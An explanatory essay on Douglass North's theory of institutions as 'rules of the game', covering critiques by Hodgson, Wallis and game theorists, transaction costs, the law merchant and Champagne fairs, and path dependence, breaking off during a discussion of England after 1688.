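# Douglass North's theory of institutions as the rules of the game

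## What does North mean by institutions?

Douglass North (1920–2015) was an American economic historian who argued that economies grow or stagnate largely because of their institutions, the rules people devise to govern their dealings with one another. He shared the 1993 Nobel prize in economics. His main statement of the theory is *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990). In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), he, John Wallis and Barry Weingast extended the theory to how societies keep political violence in check.

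In *Some Fundamental Puzzles in Economic History/Development*, North complained that the growth theory of his day overlooked the main thing, incentives. He found this remarkable for economists, whose whole theory rests on incentives. He looked for the explanation of uneven growth in the incentives that a country's institutions and organizations create. This raised what he called a still deeper puzzle, which was why poor countries don't simply adopt the institutional frameworks that make other countries rich. North answered that they do, or at least try to, and pointed to the rush to create market economies. But these attempts have seldom been enough. North (1991) wrote in *Institutions* that economic history is overwhelmingly a story of economies that failed to produce rules, with enforcement, that bring sustained growth.

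### The definition and its parts

In *An introduction to institutions and institutional change*, the opening chapter of his book, North (1990) defines institutions as "the rules of the game in a society" or, more formally, "the humanly devised constraints that shape human interaction". "Humanly devised" excludes climate, soil and gravity, which also limit what people can do. The constraints matter to economics because they change people's incentives by ruling out some actions and making others less attractive.

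Two years later, North's *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* listed three components of institutions. The first is formal rules, such as constitutions, statutes, court decisions, regulations and property rights. The second is informal constraints, which are norms of behaviour, conventions and the codes of conduct people impose on themselves. The third is the "enforcement characteristics of both", meaning how effectively breaches are punished and who punishes them, whether the culprit, through conscience, the injured party or a third party such as the state. North wrote in *Informal constraints*, a later chapter of the 1990 book, that even in the most developed economy formal rules make up a small though very important part of the constraints that shape choices.

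North compared institutions to the rules of a competitive team sport. Teams play under a written rule book and an unwritten code, such as not deliberately injuring the other side's best player. How often teams break either depends on what the referee can see and how severe the penalty is, so the rule book alone is a poor guide to how a match will go.

On a hypothetical road, the posted limit is 100 kilometres per hour, most drivers do 110, and the police fine only those above 115. The posted limit is the formal rule, and the 115 threshold is part of enforcement. Driving at 110 is behaviour, which on North's account reflects an informal constraint, a shared sense of the normal speed. Drivers who keep to 100 feel this constraint when others tailgate them.

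Anyone who predicts from the statute alone will be wrong by 10 about the typical driver. Worse, they will be wrong about what happens when something changes. If parliament lowers the limit to 90 and the police still fine only above 115, drivers at 110 still face no fine and have little reason to slow down. If the police start fining at 105 instead, many drivers will slow down even though the law has not changed. A neighbouring country that copies the speed limit copies only one of the three numbers. This explains much of North's answer to his puzzle. Governments can import formal rules quickly, but the enforcement does not come with them, and neither do the informal constraints, which can outlast even a revolution.

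### Why the players are not the rules

North insisted on distinguishing institutions from organizations. Institutions are the rules that define how the game is played, and organizations are the players trying to win it. An organization is any group of people who act together for a purpose, such as a firm, political party, regulatory agency, or university.

Separating institutions from organizations lets North explain how each influences the other. The rules determine which activities are profitable, and so which organizations people create and what skills those organizations acquire. North observed that organizations will invest in becoming better pirates where piracy brings the highest return, and in becoming more productive where productivity pays. Organizations also try to change the rules. The head of a firm that is losing money under the current rules can look for better bargains within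 them or put the same effort into politics to get them changed. An economist who treated a firm and the company law governing it as one thing could not describe how the firm influences the law.

Geoffrey Hodgson, an economist in an older institutionalist tradition, thought that North separated institutions from organizations too sharply. His paper *What Are Institutions?* (2006) defines institutions as systems of established and prevalent social rules that structure social interactions. A firm has such rules, including criteria for who belongs, principles about who is in charge, and chains of command. An organization is therefore a kind of institution, even by North's own definition. Hodgson allowed that an economist may treat a firm as a single actor, just as a mathematician may treat a satellite as a particle when plotting its path. But he objected to defining firms as single actors, because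 that rules out studying the conflict inside them.

Hodgson raised this with North by letter and published the replies. On 10 September 2002, North wrote that organizations could be considered institutions for certain purposes, but that he was interested in how whole societies change, and for that he could "forget about the internal structure" of organizations and look at the entrepreneurs who lead them. Hodgson then asked whether "organizations are players" was only an analytical convenience, and whether North would accept that organizations have internal players and rules of their own, and so are a special type of institution. On 7 October, North replied that they were "in complete agreement".

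There is now very little dispute that the same body can be a player at one level and a set of rules at another. A trade union is a player when it bargains under labour law, but its rule book also governs its members. Hodgson's remaining objection is a warning about North's method. Someone who looks only at the leaders of organizations will miss party splits or civil servants ignoring their minister, and such events sometimes decide whether a new rule takes hold.

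### What makes a rule "formal"?

The exchange over "formal" went less smoothly. Hodgson found that the word was used in at least three senses. It could mean legal as opposed to non-legal, explicit as opposed to tacit, or designed as opposed to spontaneous. He complained that North had never clearly said which he meant, and had added to the confusion by writing of formal *rules* but informal *constraints*. If all rules are formal, and institutions are rules, then all institutions are formal, and North's definition excludes the customs he cared so much about.

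North answered that formal rules are those "enforced by courts and things like that", while one's peers usually enforce informal norms by imposing costs on anyone who does not live up to them. Because the enforcement differs, he did not regard a norm as a rule in the same sense. Hodgson took this as confirmation that North had confined institutions to law. That seems too strong. Hodgson's reading depends on the phrase "rules of the game", but in the other half of the 1990 definition North referred to constraints, and in 1991 and 1992 he listed informal constraints among the components of institutions. He used the word "rule" carelessly, but he still counted custom as part of institutions.

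Hodgson later moved towards North's usage. In 2006 he advised scholars to abandon the words "formal" and "informal" or to use them with extreme care. By the time he wrote *Formal and informal institutions* (Hodgson 2025), the words had spread too far for that. He counted 570 articles containing "informal institution" in the JSTOR journal archive for 1950 to 1999, and 3,057 for the present century so far. He now proposes to tie "formal" to law, so that a rule is formal if the state could enforce it as a last resort, even if it hardly ever has to. The rule about which side of the road to drive on is therefore formal, although it mostly enforces itself. Table manners remain informal even when they are written down in a printed guide. The political scientists Gretchen Helmke and Steven Levitsky had used "officially sanctioned channels" to separate formal from informal institutions, which Hodgson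 finds too vague. He doubts, for example, that French governments' attempts to ban some words and promote others turn the French language into a formal institution.

When the economists Claudia Williamson and Carrie Kerekes compared the effects of formal and informal institutions, they counted only constraints on government as formal. According to Hodgson, this narrow definition had a major impact on the design and findings of their studies. He acknowledges that his own distinction is awkward too, because "informal" covers both customs that support the law, such as a handshake between neighbours, and practices that break it, such as hiding a business from the tax office. Anyone who recommends strengthening informal institutions therefore has to say which kind they mean.

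John Wallis, North's co-author on the 2009 book, would give up the distinction. In *Why a Theory of Institutions cannot include both Rules and Norms*, Wallis (2019) redefines institutions as "agreed upon rules", where agreement means a deliberate act by two or more people. A couple's arrangement about the household bills then counts as an institution, just as a constitution does. Norms do not count, because they are patterns that people notice and follow without having agreed to them. Wallis adds that people always follow norms, since a norm that too few people follow is no longer a norm, but that they often do not follow rules, and some rules work better as a result.

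Wallis takes an example from his years on building sites. Union rules reserved nailing for carpenters, but labourers drove nails all the time when a carpenter was content to let them, and nobody considered it a breach. The rule still allowed a new pair to start work without negotiating, and a labourer whose carpenter changed his mind had no grounds to complain to the boss. Wallis calls this a default rule, one that applies only when somebody invokes it. His evidence from family law is stronger. Citing research from 1979, he notes that a judge settles the terms in fewer than ten percent of American divorces, but the other couples bargain knowing what a judge would impose.

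Default rules add to North's scheme, which has no obvious place for a rule that matters without being obeyed. But they do not account for every rule that people ignore. The speed limit is not a default rule, since the police patrol the road without waiting for a driver to complain. Wallis also accepts that his definition has a serious drawback. Anyone who wants to call both rules and norms institutions must give up the single theory of both that North was seeking.

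### Rules or equilibria?

A more radical challenge comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. An equilibrium in game theory is a pattern of behaviour that nobody can gain by abandoning as long as the others keep to it. According to *The Rules of the Game* (Shepsle 2016), North takes the rules as given and asks what equilibria arise among people who follow them, whereas his rivals see the rules themselves as part of a larger equilibrium.

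Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, use the American habit of driving on the right to explain the appeal of the rival equilibrium view. The law requires it, but people keep right because they expect oncoming drivers to do the same and want to avoid a crash. If a legislature decreed that women drive on the right and men on the left, no one would have reason to comply, and the decree would never become an institution. People respond to how they expect others to behave, including police officers and judges, who have motives of their own. North treated enforcement as a cost that comes with a rule, whereas on the equilibrium view the economist also has to explain why police officers and judges enforce it.

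Greif and Kingston discuss a real case that bears directly on the invented example, in which drivers do 110. The limit on Massachusetts highways is 65 miles per hour, but drivers widely ignore it, and police sometimes stop a car doing 85 but never one doing 68. A follower of North would say that motorists and police observe an informal rule with a higher limit. Greif and Kingston reply that this only names the behavior that needs explaining. They have a point, because an informal rule of 110 doesn't explain why drivers do 110 unless someone can find evidence of the rule besides the cars' speeds. Incentives explain the behavior better. The police don't want to stop half the traffic, drivers choose a speed a little below the one that brings a fine, and neither side gains by changing its conduct alone.

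Yet that account would work equally well if the police drew their line at 120 or 125, and it doesn't explain who chose 100 for the sign. The rules view is stronger here because its adherents study how rules are chosen. They examine who expects to gain from a change and whose agreement the higher-level rules require, a majority in a democracy or perhaps one man in a dictatorship. Greif and Kingston accept this and describe the two approaches as complements, with the rules view explaining how rules are selected and the equilibrium view explaining what motivates people to follow them.

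In *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (2014), the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala tried to combine the accounts of institutions as rules and as equilibria by describing institutions as rules in equilibrium. They start from a game about land, in which each of two people can use a plot or stay off it. The first number in each cell is your payoff, and the second is the other person's.

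| | Other uses the plot | Other stays off |
|---|---|---|
| **You use the plot** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **You stay off** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both use the plot, they fight and both get nothing. The game has two stable outcomes in which one person uses the land and the other gives way, but the payoffs don't determine who uses it. If both follow the rule "whoever came first uses the land", neither has a reason to break it, because a latecomer who uses the land anyway gets 0 instead of 1, and a first-comer who stays off it gets 1 instead of 2. If each arrives first half the time, each averages 1.5. If they instead chose at random and independently, each would average only 1 in equilibrium.

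So far this is a pure equilibrium account, and Hindriks and Guala think it counts too many things as institutions. Males of the woodland butterfly *Pararge aegeria* hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor, and when an intruder arrives, the occupant nearly always keeps the patch after a short skirmish. This is the same solution to the land game, but few people would say that butterflies have property. The butterflies can play only this equilibrium, whereas people can put the rule into words and then replace it, say by drawing lots. Hindriks and Guala therefore add the condition that the people involved must be able to represent the equilibrium in symbols. A rule that exists in words but isn't an equilibrium is not an institution either. For example, a French law of 1799 forbade women to wear trousers and was still on the books in 2010, long after anyone had tried to apply it.

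Wallis's default rules are hard to fit into this synthesis, since what workers did on his building site always differed from the written rule. The equilibrium theorists have a partial answer. Greif and Kingston note that a regular procedure need not be a frequent one. Congress rarely impeaches a president, for example, but everyone knows how it would go. Similarly, a carpenter and a labourer act on a shared expectation of what would happen if one of them complained, which explains why the nail rule matters even though people ignore it. But Wallis is right that an observer who had only their behaviour to go on could watch the site for weeks without discovering the rule.

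The combined view also makes North's answer to his own puzzle more precise. A government can copy the wording of a foreign statute, but it cannot legislate the expectation that others, including officials, will act on it. Whether conduct changes depends on whether people come to hold that expectation.

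## Why does trade between strangers need rules and enforcement?

North started from an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. Standard theory holds that competitive markets are efficient, but in North's 1992 account, Coase pointed out that this is true only if transacting costs nothing. When it is costly for buyers to find out what they are buying and to hold sellers to the bargain, institutions matter because they affect which trades are worth making.

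In *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, North wrote that Coase and most of his followers had not explored how property rights and other institutions come about. Game theorists could show that people keep agreements when they gain more by keeping them than by breaking them. North called this a more or less trivial solution and thought game theorists had not explained how a society comes to meet that condition.

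### When is an enforcer unnecessary?

According to North, self-interested people usually find it worthwhile to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, know how the others have behaved in the past, and are few in number. Trade within a village comes close to meeting all three conditions, but impersonal exchange, which is trade between strangers who may never meet again, meets none of them.

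In a hypothetical trade, each side gains 50 if both are honest, but a cheat gains 90. A neighbour who cheats gains an extra 40 now but loses the 50 he would have made by trading again next year. He has no reason to cheat if he values next year's money at more than 80 percent of this year's. A neighbour who is about to move away has no future trade to lose, and neither does a passing stranger, so the stranger gains 40 by cheating and gives up nothing. Anyone who sees this will refuse to trade with him, and each side then loses the 50 it could have had.

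A penalty can deter the stranger from cheating. If the authorities catch half of all cheats, the penalty must be at least 80, because a 50% chance of losing 80 offsets the extra 40 gained by cheating. If they catch only a quarter, it must be at least 160, which may be more than the cheat owns.

### What does it cost to make a trade?

Economists had long studied transformation costs, the costs of physically producing a good. North added transaction costs. *A transaction cost theory of exchange*, the fourth chapter of his 1990 book, describes these as the costs of measuring what people exchange, protecting rights, and enforcing agreements.

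North illustrated the problem of measurement with a purchase of twenty oranges for $3.00. The buyer cares about the amount of juice, its taste and its vitamin C content, but pays by the orange. Finding out what is inside takes effort, and a seller who already knows can profit from the buyer's ignorance. North saw an extreme form of this problem in the *suq*, the bazaar of North Africa and the Middle East. There are no published prices, weights and measures are only partly standardized, and people haggle over every aspect of a deal. Traders make money by knowing more than the other side, so they try to raise the other side's transaction costs. Buyers and sellers protect themselves by returning to the same partners, so that they are no longer dealing with complete strangers.

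North put these costs into a simple account:

net gain = gross gain − costs of measuring and policing − losses from imperfect monitoring

The last item never disappears completely, because beyond some point closer monitoring costs more than it saves. North took an extreme case from the economist Yoram Barzel's work on slavery. Slave owners had enormous power to punish, but policing slaves was expensive, so even an owner could profit by granting them certain rights in return for more output.

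In the invented trade, the two sides together stand to gain 100. If measuring costs 15, policing costs 20 and imperfect monitoring loses another 10, the joint gain falls to 55, and the trade is still well worth making. Where courts are weak, the same items might come to 30, 50 and 30, or 110 in all. Nobody would then make the trade, even though the goods and the cost of producing them are the same. A trade with a gross gain of 150 would still be worth making, so weak courts allow some trade between strangers, but only the most profitable.

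### Who does the enforcing?

North's definition of institutions includes three kinds of enforcement. First-party enforcement is the stranger's own conscience, which keeps him honest if cheating would trouble him more than the extra 40 would please him. North gave conscience a larger role than economists usually do, and argued that people's beliefs about whether the rules are fair matter most where measurement and enforcement are expensive. Second-party enforcement is retaliation by the victim, which deters the neighbour but not someone who will never be back. Third-party enforcement is punishment by someone outside the deal, either the community, which can shun the cheat, or the state, which can seize his goods.

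North distinguished three broad forms of exchange by how people combine these methods. The oldest is small-scale personal exchange, in which people share values and deal with each other repeatedly. Transaction costs are low, but transformation costs are high because there is little specialization. The second is impersonal exchange backed by kinship, hostages, bonds or merchants' codes of conduct. Jewish traders in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, for example, kept each other informed and jointly shunned agents who broke their code. The third is impersonal exchange with third-party enforcement, which North considered essential to modern economies. It allows far more specialization, and so cheaper production, but societies have to spend heavily on transacting. North did not think societies inevitably move from one form to the next.

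### How much of the economy is transacting?

In *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970*, Wallis and North (1986) tried to measure how large transaction costs were. They defined a buyer's transaction costs as everything he spends on a purchase that does not go to the seller, and a seller's as everything he would not have to spend if he were selling to himself. The estate agent's fee on a house sale is therefore a transaction cost. The cost of delivering a sofa is not, because a seller who wanted the sofa in his own living room would also have to move it.

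They then counted in two ways. For finance, insurance, real estate and wholesale and retail trade, whose main business is transacting, they counted all the resources used. For other industries, they counted the wages of people in transacting jobs, such as managers, clerks, foremen, salespeople and accountants. They were unsure how to classify some cases. For example, they imagined a castaway who locks his door to keep out a clever monkey, and asked whether the lock is a transaction cost when nobody has exchanged anything. "Frankly we do not know the answer," they wrote, but they counted police and guards anyway.

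North later summarized the result as a rise in transaction costs from 25 percent of gross national product in 1870 to 45 percent in 1970. Shops and wholesalers account for little of the increase, since they used 16 percent of output in 1869 and 18 percent in 1972. Much of the change took place inside firms that make things or provide other services. Wallis and North found that the share of the labour force in transacting jobs grew from 15 percent in 1900 to 38 percent in 1970.

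These figures make it hard to defend a theory in which transacting is free, but they do not show that transacting became more expensive or that the money was wasted. Total spending can rise when transacting gets cheaper, because people then make many more trades. Wallis and North also measured only services that people pay for, so a lawyer's fee counts but a buyer's weekends spent looking at houses do not. Some of the rise may therefore come from people paying for work they used to do themselves. A small transaction sector can also be a sign of very bad institutions, because a trade that nobody makes adds nothing to the total. In the invented example, people spend 35 on measuring and policing when courts are good, and nothing when courts are weak, because there is no trade.

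### Could merchants manage without the state?

North's strongest claim was that a complex economy needs a third party with the power to coerce. As trade spreads, cheating becomes more profitable and people know less about their partners, so private methods of enforcement become too costly, while a state can police many agreements at once. But he did not think states did this well. In *Enforcement*, another chapter of the 1990 book, he argued that enforcement is usually imperfect because it is costly to measure whether someone has kept a contract and because enforcers have their own interests, which for rulers include seizing property.

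In the same year, however, North co-wrote the best-known argument that merchants once managed without state coercion. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled the "law merchant", the commercial code that they believed private judges had applied in medieval Europe. They had in mind the fairs of Champagne, where merchants from distant places exchanged promises to deliver or pay later. Local officers could not reach a trader who broke his promise after leaving the fair.

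In the model, two honest traders earn 1 each and two cheats earn nothing. Someone who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If everyone knew everyone else's record, honesty could survive even if no pair ever met twice. The next merchant would punish the cheat, and would face punishment himself if he did not. If nobody knows anything about a new partner's past, everyone cheats. Medieval trade had grown too large for the first situation, so Milgrom and colleagues added a judge who keeps records but has no power to force anyone to pay. Each trade then goes through six steps:

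1. Each trader may pay the judge to learn whether his partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim may complain to the judge, at his own expense, but only if he made the enquiry in step 1.
4. The judge establishes what happened and awards damages if the complaint is valid.
5. The cheat pays or refuses.
6. The judge records any unpaid judgment, and other traders then refuse to deal honestly with that person.

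Checking a stranger's record benefits all merchants, so each would prefer to leave the expense to others, and the scheme would fail. The third step solves this problem by giving every trader a selfish reason to check, since a trader who does so also gains the right to complain.

Honest trade is stable in the model if

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C)

Here Q is the cost of an enquiry, C the cost of a complaint, J the damages and α what a cheat earns. The function f gives what it costs someone to pay a given sum, which may be more than the sum itself. The discount factor δ is the value today of 1 earned in the next trade, and it is higher when people trade more often. The left side is the value of all future honest trade, which a cheat loses if he refuses to pay the damages, and it must be at least as large as the cost of paying them. That cost must be large enough to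 cancel the profit from cheating, and the damages must cover the victim's cost of complaining.

In the harshest case that Milgrom and colleagues tabulated, an honest trader earns 1 and a cheat earns 7. An enquiry costs a third of the honest trader's profit, a complaint costs 3, and half of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim. Paying damages costs the cheat 6, which cancels his extra profit, and the victim receives 3, which just covers the complaint. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, future honest trade is also worth 6 to the cheat, so he is just willing to pay. If merchants traded a little less often, he would do better to refuse to pay.

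The judge might be dishonest too. Milgrom and colleagues showed that the system can survive a judge who demands money from an honest trader by threatening to damage his reputation. The trader refuses because he can expect further demands if he pays once, and the judge loses a fee. They did not solve the case they considered hardest, in which a trader bribes the judge to hide an unpaid judgment.

On this account, long-distance trade was possible without states, but states made it cheaper. When an officer can seize a debtor's property, merchants no longer have to pay for an enquiry before every deal. This account replaces North's claim that such trade needs coercion with the more plausible claim that coercion makes it cheaper.

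### What happened at the Champagne fairs?

Historians have objected that the enforcement at the fairs was public. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, described four tiers of courts under the counts of Champagne, most of which could hear cases involving foreign merchants. By 1176 the count's provosts were hearing cases in wooden lodges at the fairs. Officials called fair-wardens appear in the records from 1174. By the 1220s they held a court throughout each fair, and by the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants also used town and church courts. In 1278, for instance, a Florentine told the mayor's court in Provins that he and his associates had received payment of a debt from the fair.

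This evidence seriously weakens the model as a historical account. The fairs became pre-eminent in Europe around 1180, so the count's courts were there from the beginning and did not replace an earlier private system. The record is thinner for the first decades, since the earliest known contract witnessed by the wardens dates from 1225. But even Milgrom and colleagues wrote that the fairs imprisoned merchants caught cheating, which is hard to reconcile with the model's assumption that judges could not coerce.

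The model fits events outside Champagne better. When Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed merchants in Italy on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims received compensation. His wardens made a similar threat against the citizens of Artois in the 1280s. The count and his wardens were public officials, but where they could not use force, they relied on the sanction in the model, the loss of future trade.

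The legal historian Emily Kadens has attacked the wider idea of a law merchant. In *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (2004), she argued that merchants did have customs, but that these worked within a framework of police power and might not have regulated commerce without it. In *The Medieval Law Merchant*, she concluded that medieval commerce had little room for a specialized body of law and that merchants had little need of one. In *Pre-Modern Credit Networks and the Limits of Reputation* (2015), she described credit networks that reached the whole of society and that private people built with little or no help from governments, but she disputed the assumption that concern for reputation was enough to keep people in them honest.

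The model still proves that a boycott can work among strangers if someone keeps the records. But it lacks a historical example of a large impersonal market that ran this way without coercion, which the Champagne fairs were supposed to provide. North's claim in his book that such markets need a coercive third party has therefore held up better than the article he co-wrote the same year, although one set of fairs cannot show that coercion is always necessary.

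### Can a court work without police?

Milgrom and colleagues also assumed that everyone agrees on what cheating is. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast 2011) drops that assumption. In its model, one seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, and nobody can coerce anyone. Each buyer has his own view of what the seller owes him, and the others cannot work out what that view is. For example, a late delivery may ruin a buyer who keeps no stock but hardly matter to one with a full warehouse.

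Suppose a seller has two buyers, each paying 100 for goods that cost the seller 60 to deliver properly. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 60. If only that buyer stays away next time, the seller loses 40 in profit, so cheating is still profitable. If both stay away, the seller loses 80 and cheating is unprofitable. Deterrence therefore depends on the second buyer, who has suffered no harm, would have to give up a purchase, and cannot tell whether the first buyer's complaint is justified.

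Hadfield and Weingast's solution is an institution that only classifies conduct, publicly, as wrongful or not. Both buyers can then boycott the seller on the same occasions. The uninjured buyer joins in because staying out would reveal that he no longer thinks the public standard worth defending. The seller would conclude that the boycotts were over, and this buyer would lose his own protection too. He will give up trade with the seller only if the standard agrees with his own judgment often enough and he can predict how it will apply to him. Hadfield and Weingast argue that the standard therefore has to be general, stable, impersonal and open to argument, qualities that legal philosophers associate with the rule of law.

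The argument also applies to courts backed by police. Suppliers, lenders and customers learn from a ruling whom to avoid, and officers learn whose goods to seize. According to Econlib, Hadfield and Weingast later argued that the rule of law is stable only where private people do a substantial amount of the enforcing.

A reviewer for the International Center for Law & Economics called the model an existence proof rather than an empirical prediction. It shows that such an order is possible, but Hadfield and Weingast left open how one would arise. The model also depends on small numbers. With two buyers, each knows that the boycott fails without him, but among thousands, one person could keep buying unnoticed. The standard also doesn't have to protect everyone. Hadfield and Weingast consider a third buyer whom the boycott doesn't need. If the first two buyers belong to the elite and the third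 is a peasant, the order will hold even if the institution's rules don't cover wrongs against the peasant.

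## Why do societies keep rules that make them poorer?

Early in his career, North would have doubted that societies keep such rules for long. He became interested in institutions through a study of ocean shipping that he published in 1968. The Dutch *fluyt*, a cargo ship designed in the sixteenth century, carried twice the load of its rivals with a smaller crew. But pirates forced merchants on most ocean routes to pay for guns and extra men, and the fluyt was not a warship. According to *Pursuing a Grand Theory* (Telles, 2024), North concluded that the decline of piracy did the most to make shipping more productive. Merchants already had the fluyt and could use it once the seas were safer.

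### How North changed his mind

In *The Rise of the Western World* (1973), North and Robert Thomas treated institutions as efficient responses to changing prices. The plague of 1347–52 killed at least a third of Europe's people and made labour scarce. Lords in western Europe had to offer better terms to keep their workers, and serfdom gradually gave way to tenancies. But serfdom returned in eastern Europe after the same shock, so something besides prices must decide whether scarce labour frees peasants.

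Critics also disputed the idea that serfdom had been efficient. According to Telles, Stefano Fenoaltea denied that serfs had traded their labour for protection and thought that even rents paid in produce would have worked better than forced labour. The economists Binger and Hoffman found the argument circular. Nobody in the Middle Ages recorded transaction costs, so a historian has to infer them, and can easily infer whatever costs would make the surviving rule look like the best one.

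North's next book, *Structure and Change in Economic History* (1981), centred on a self-interested ruler. Suppose an economy produces 1,000 when trade is open to everyone. The ruler could take a tenth in tax, but tracking down thousands of traders costs him 70, leaving him 30. If he sells monopolies to a few guilds instead, output falls to 800, but the guilds pay him 60 and are easy to collect from. He is 30 better off, while the country produces 200 less. The traders could afford to pay him more than the guilds do, but they would have to organize the payment and then trust him not to sell the monopolies anyway.

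North thought that the kings of France had made this kind of choice when they sold monopolies to guilds. A ruler who goes too far may lose his throne to a rival who offers better terms, but a ruler without serious rivals can keep bad rules for a long time. In his 1981 book, North still assumed that competition eliminates inefficient institutions, except in politics, as Hodgson (2016) points out in *Introduction to the Douglass C. North Memorial Issue*. He abandoned that assumption only in his 1990 book, where he argued that inefficient rules can survive even in competitive markets. He then had to explain why bad rules outlive the rulers who made them.

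### How do bad rules outlast their makers?

North starts from the point that organizations learn whatever skills the rules reward. Pirate crews, for example, learn naval warfare, merchant shipping routes, how well their victims are armed and where to sell the booty. Suppose a captain earns 100 a year from raiding and could eventually earn 120 from honest trade, but only 40 while he learns the business. He may well stay a pirate, although he would have chosen trade if he had started with no skill in either.

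In *Institutional Change*, North identifies entrepreneurs as the agents of change, by which he means the people who make decisions in political and economic organizations. They try to change the rules when that looks more profitable than bargaining within them. Since the existing rules brought their organizations into being, most of them want adjustments and few want a new system. A pirate captain, for example, might lobby for a better harbour but would be unlikely to lobby for a navy that could suppress piracy.

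Competition makes organizations learn faster, because those that don't may fail. North (2005), in *Institutions and the Performance of Economies Over Time*, argued that competition therefore speeds up institutional change, whereas a secure monopoly need not change. But faster change is not necessarily improvement, because competition can also make pirates better at piracy.

North argued that people may not notice that the rules are making them poor, because they interpret their situation and judge their options through beliefs he called mental models. They learn these beliefs partly from their culture and partly from experience, so two people can draw different lessons from the same event. Experience would eventually correct mistaken beliefs if people received full information about the results of their choices. But they rarely do, and conditions often change before the lesson is clear, so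 someone can hold a mistaken belief for a lifetime without meeting an event that refutes it.

North gave the American Revolution as an example. After 1763 many colonists believed that British policy would destroy their economy. North thought they were wrong, since Canada did very well inside the empire. But they acted on the belief, and the British did not foresee how violently they would react to modest taxes. North made a similar argument about Latin America in the 1990 book. According to influential theories there, poverty resulted from the terms of trade with industrial countries, so the recommended policies left the existing institutions in place.

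The role of beliefs is the hardest part of North's theory to test, because an economist who dislikes a policy can always say that its supporters have a faulty mental model. That claim explains the policy only if there is evidence of the supporters' beliefs other than the policy itself, such as the colonists' pamphlets, and some way to show that they would have chosen differently if they had believed something else.

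### Increasing returns

North took the idea of path dependence from research on technology. In his theory, it means that earlier institutions shape which later changes are possible and profitable. The economist Paul David had used the idea to explain why typists still use the QWERTY keyboard, and Brian Arthur had given four reasons why a technology can become more attractive as more people adopt it. North applied all four to institutions.

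The first reason is setup costs. Americans had to draft a constitution in 1787 and get the states to ratify it, but keeping it for another year takes far less effort than writing a new one. The second is learning effects. Lawyers, officials and firms become skilled at working under the rules they have, and much of that skill would be useless under others. The third is coordination effects, which arise because people's arrangements depend on each other. A bank that lends against land relies on the same property law as the farmer, the surveyor and the court, so none of them can profitably switch alone. The fourth is adaptive expectations. As more people sign contracts under a rule, everyone becomes more confident that it will last, and still more people sign.

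A society becomes stuck on a bad path when increasing returns combine with costly transactions and poor information. North argued in 1990 that, even with increasing returns, the long-run path would be efficient if markets were competitive and transacting cost almost nothing, because people would see their mistakes and bargain their way out of them.

The forces that keep bad rules in place can also preserve good ones. The Northwest Ordinance of 1787, which set the terms for settling the land north of the Ohio River, gave settlers full ownership and clear rules of inheritance. In North's view, Congress later made mistakes, including the Homestead Act's inefficient limits on farm size. But the earlier rules made land cheap to transfer, so farmers could buy and combine plots until their farms reached a sensible size.

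Most change is gradual because each additional rule change creates more losers, and so more opposition. People therefore push where resistance is weakest. Feudalism in western Europe, for example, ended through thousands of small changes to agreements between lords and serfs.

Revolutions happen when the parties to a conflict have no institutions through which to compromise, or when their leaders cannot compromise without losing their followers. Revolutions change less than they promise, partly because old customs still solve everyday problems that the new laws do not. The revolutionary coalition also tends to break up, as groups that agreed only in hating the old regime quarrel over the rewards, and supporters who made sacrifices to defeat an oppressor become less willing to make them once he is gone.

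### The bazaar, the fair and the two Americas

The *suq*, or bazaar, shows how people can work hard at improving their position without improving the rules. In some towns, 40 to 50 percent of the labour force works there. A trader who gets better at haggling earns more but doesn't change how the bazaar works for the next trader. Merchants at medieval European fairs also gained from haggling well, but North argued that they could also profit from setting up merchant courts, finding ways to discount bills of exchange (written promises of later payment), or paying a prince to protect goods on the road. These investments gradually changed the rules for everyone.

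North argued that traders in the suq did not set up courts because they had no political institutions capable of enforcing contracts, without which such ventures would not be profitable. Europe's rulers, by contrast, competed with each other in war and needed revenue, so they had reason to bargain with merchants. This explanation gives rulers a larger role than merchants' ingenuity, and the evidence from Champagne supports that emphasis, since the count's courts were there from the start. But it leaves open why some places had rulers who found it worthwhile to provide courts.

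North's larger comparison was between English and Spanish America. England founded its colonies during the century in which Parliament was fighting the Crown for power, and the settlers brought elected assemblies and full ownership of land. Spain conquered its empire just as the Castilian parliament was losing influence. It ruled through a central bureaucracy that regulated economic life in detail, so the way to get rich was to gain influence over officials. The wars of independence became a struggle over who would control that bureaucracy. The new republics adopted constitutions inspired by the US Constitution, but their attempts at federalism failed, and one country after another went back to central control.

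The comparison fits path dependence well, but it cannot show that institutions were the cause. The Spanish conquered large farming societies in Mexico and Peru, whose people they could tax and put to work. The English found no comparable population to exploit. North observed that Spain enforced its rules most strictly in the populous and valuable regions. Perhaps the land and its inhabitants determined both the institutions and the later poverty.

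### Did England's new constitution make its promises believable?

A sudden change of rules within one country avoids some of this difficulty, because the land and most of the people stay the same. In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters replaced James II with William and Mary and limited the powers of the Crown. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argued that this gave England a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because whoever made it would not benefit from breaking it or cannot break it.

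Earlier kings had been unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I raised almost £100,000 in London at 10 percent for one year. When the year was up, he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal. His lenders then received nothing until 1628. A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay, but future loans matter less to a king at war, who may lose his throne.

After 1688 the Crown could not dismiss judges at will, and it could not change the terms of a loan without Parliament, where the wealthy had representatives who could refuse. The king had reason to accept these limits because two of his predecessors had lost their thrones, and in return Parliament voted him enough tax to fight France. Parliament could not easily plunder the country in his place, because only the Crown could propose spending and the courts were independent of both. The Bank of England, founded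 in 1694, added a private safeguard. It managed the government's loans and would have had to stop its own payments if the government stopped paying interest, so a default would have cut off the next loan.

North and Weingast looked for the effects in the market for government debt.

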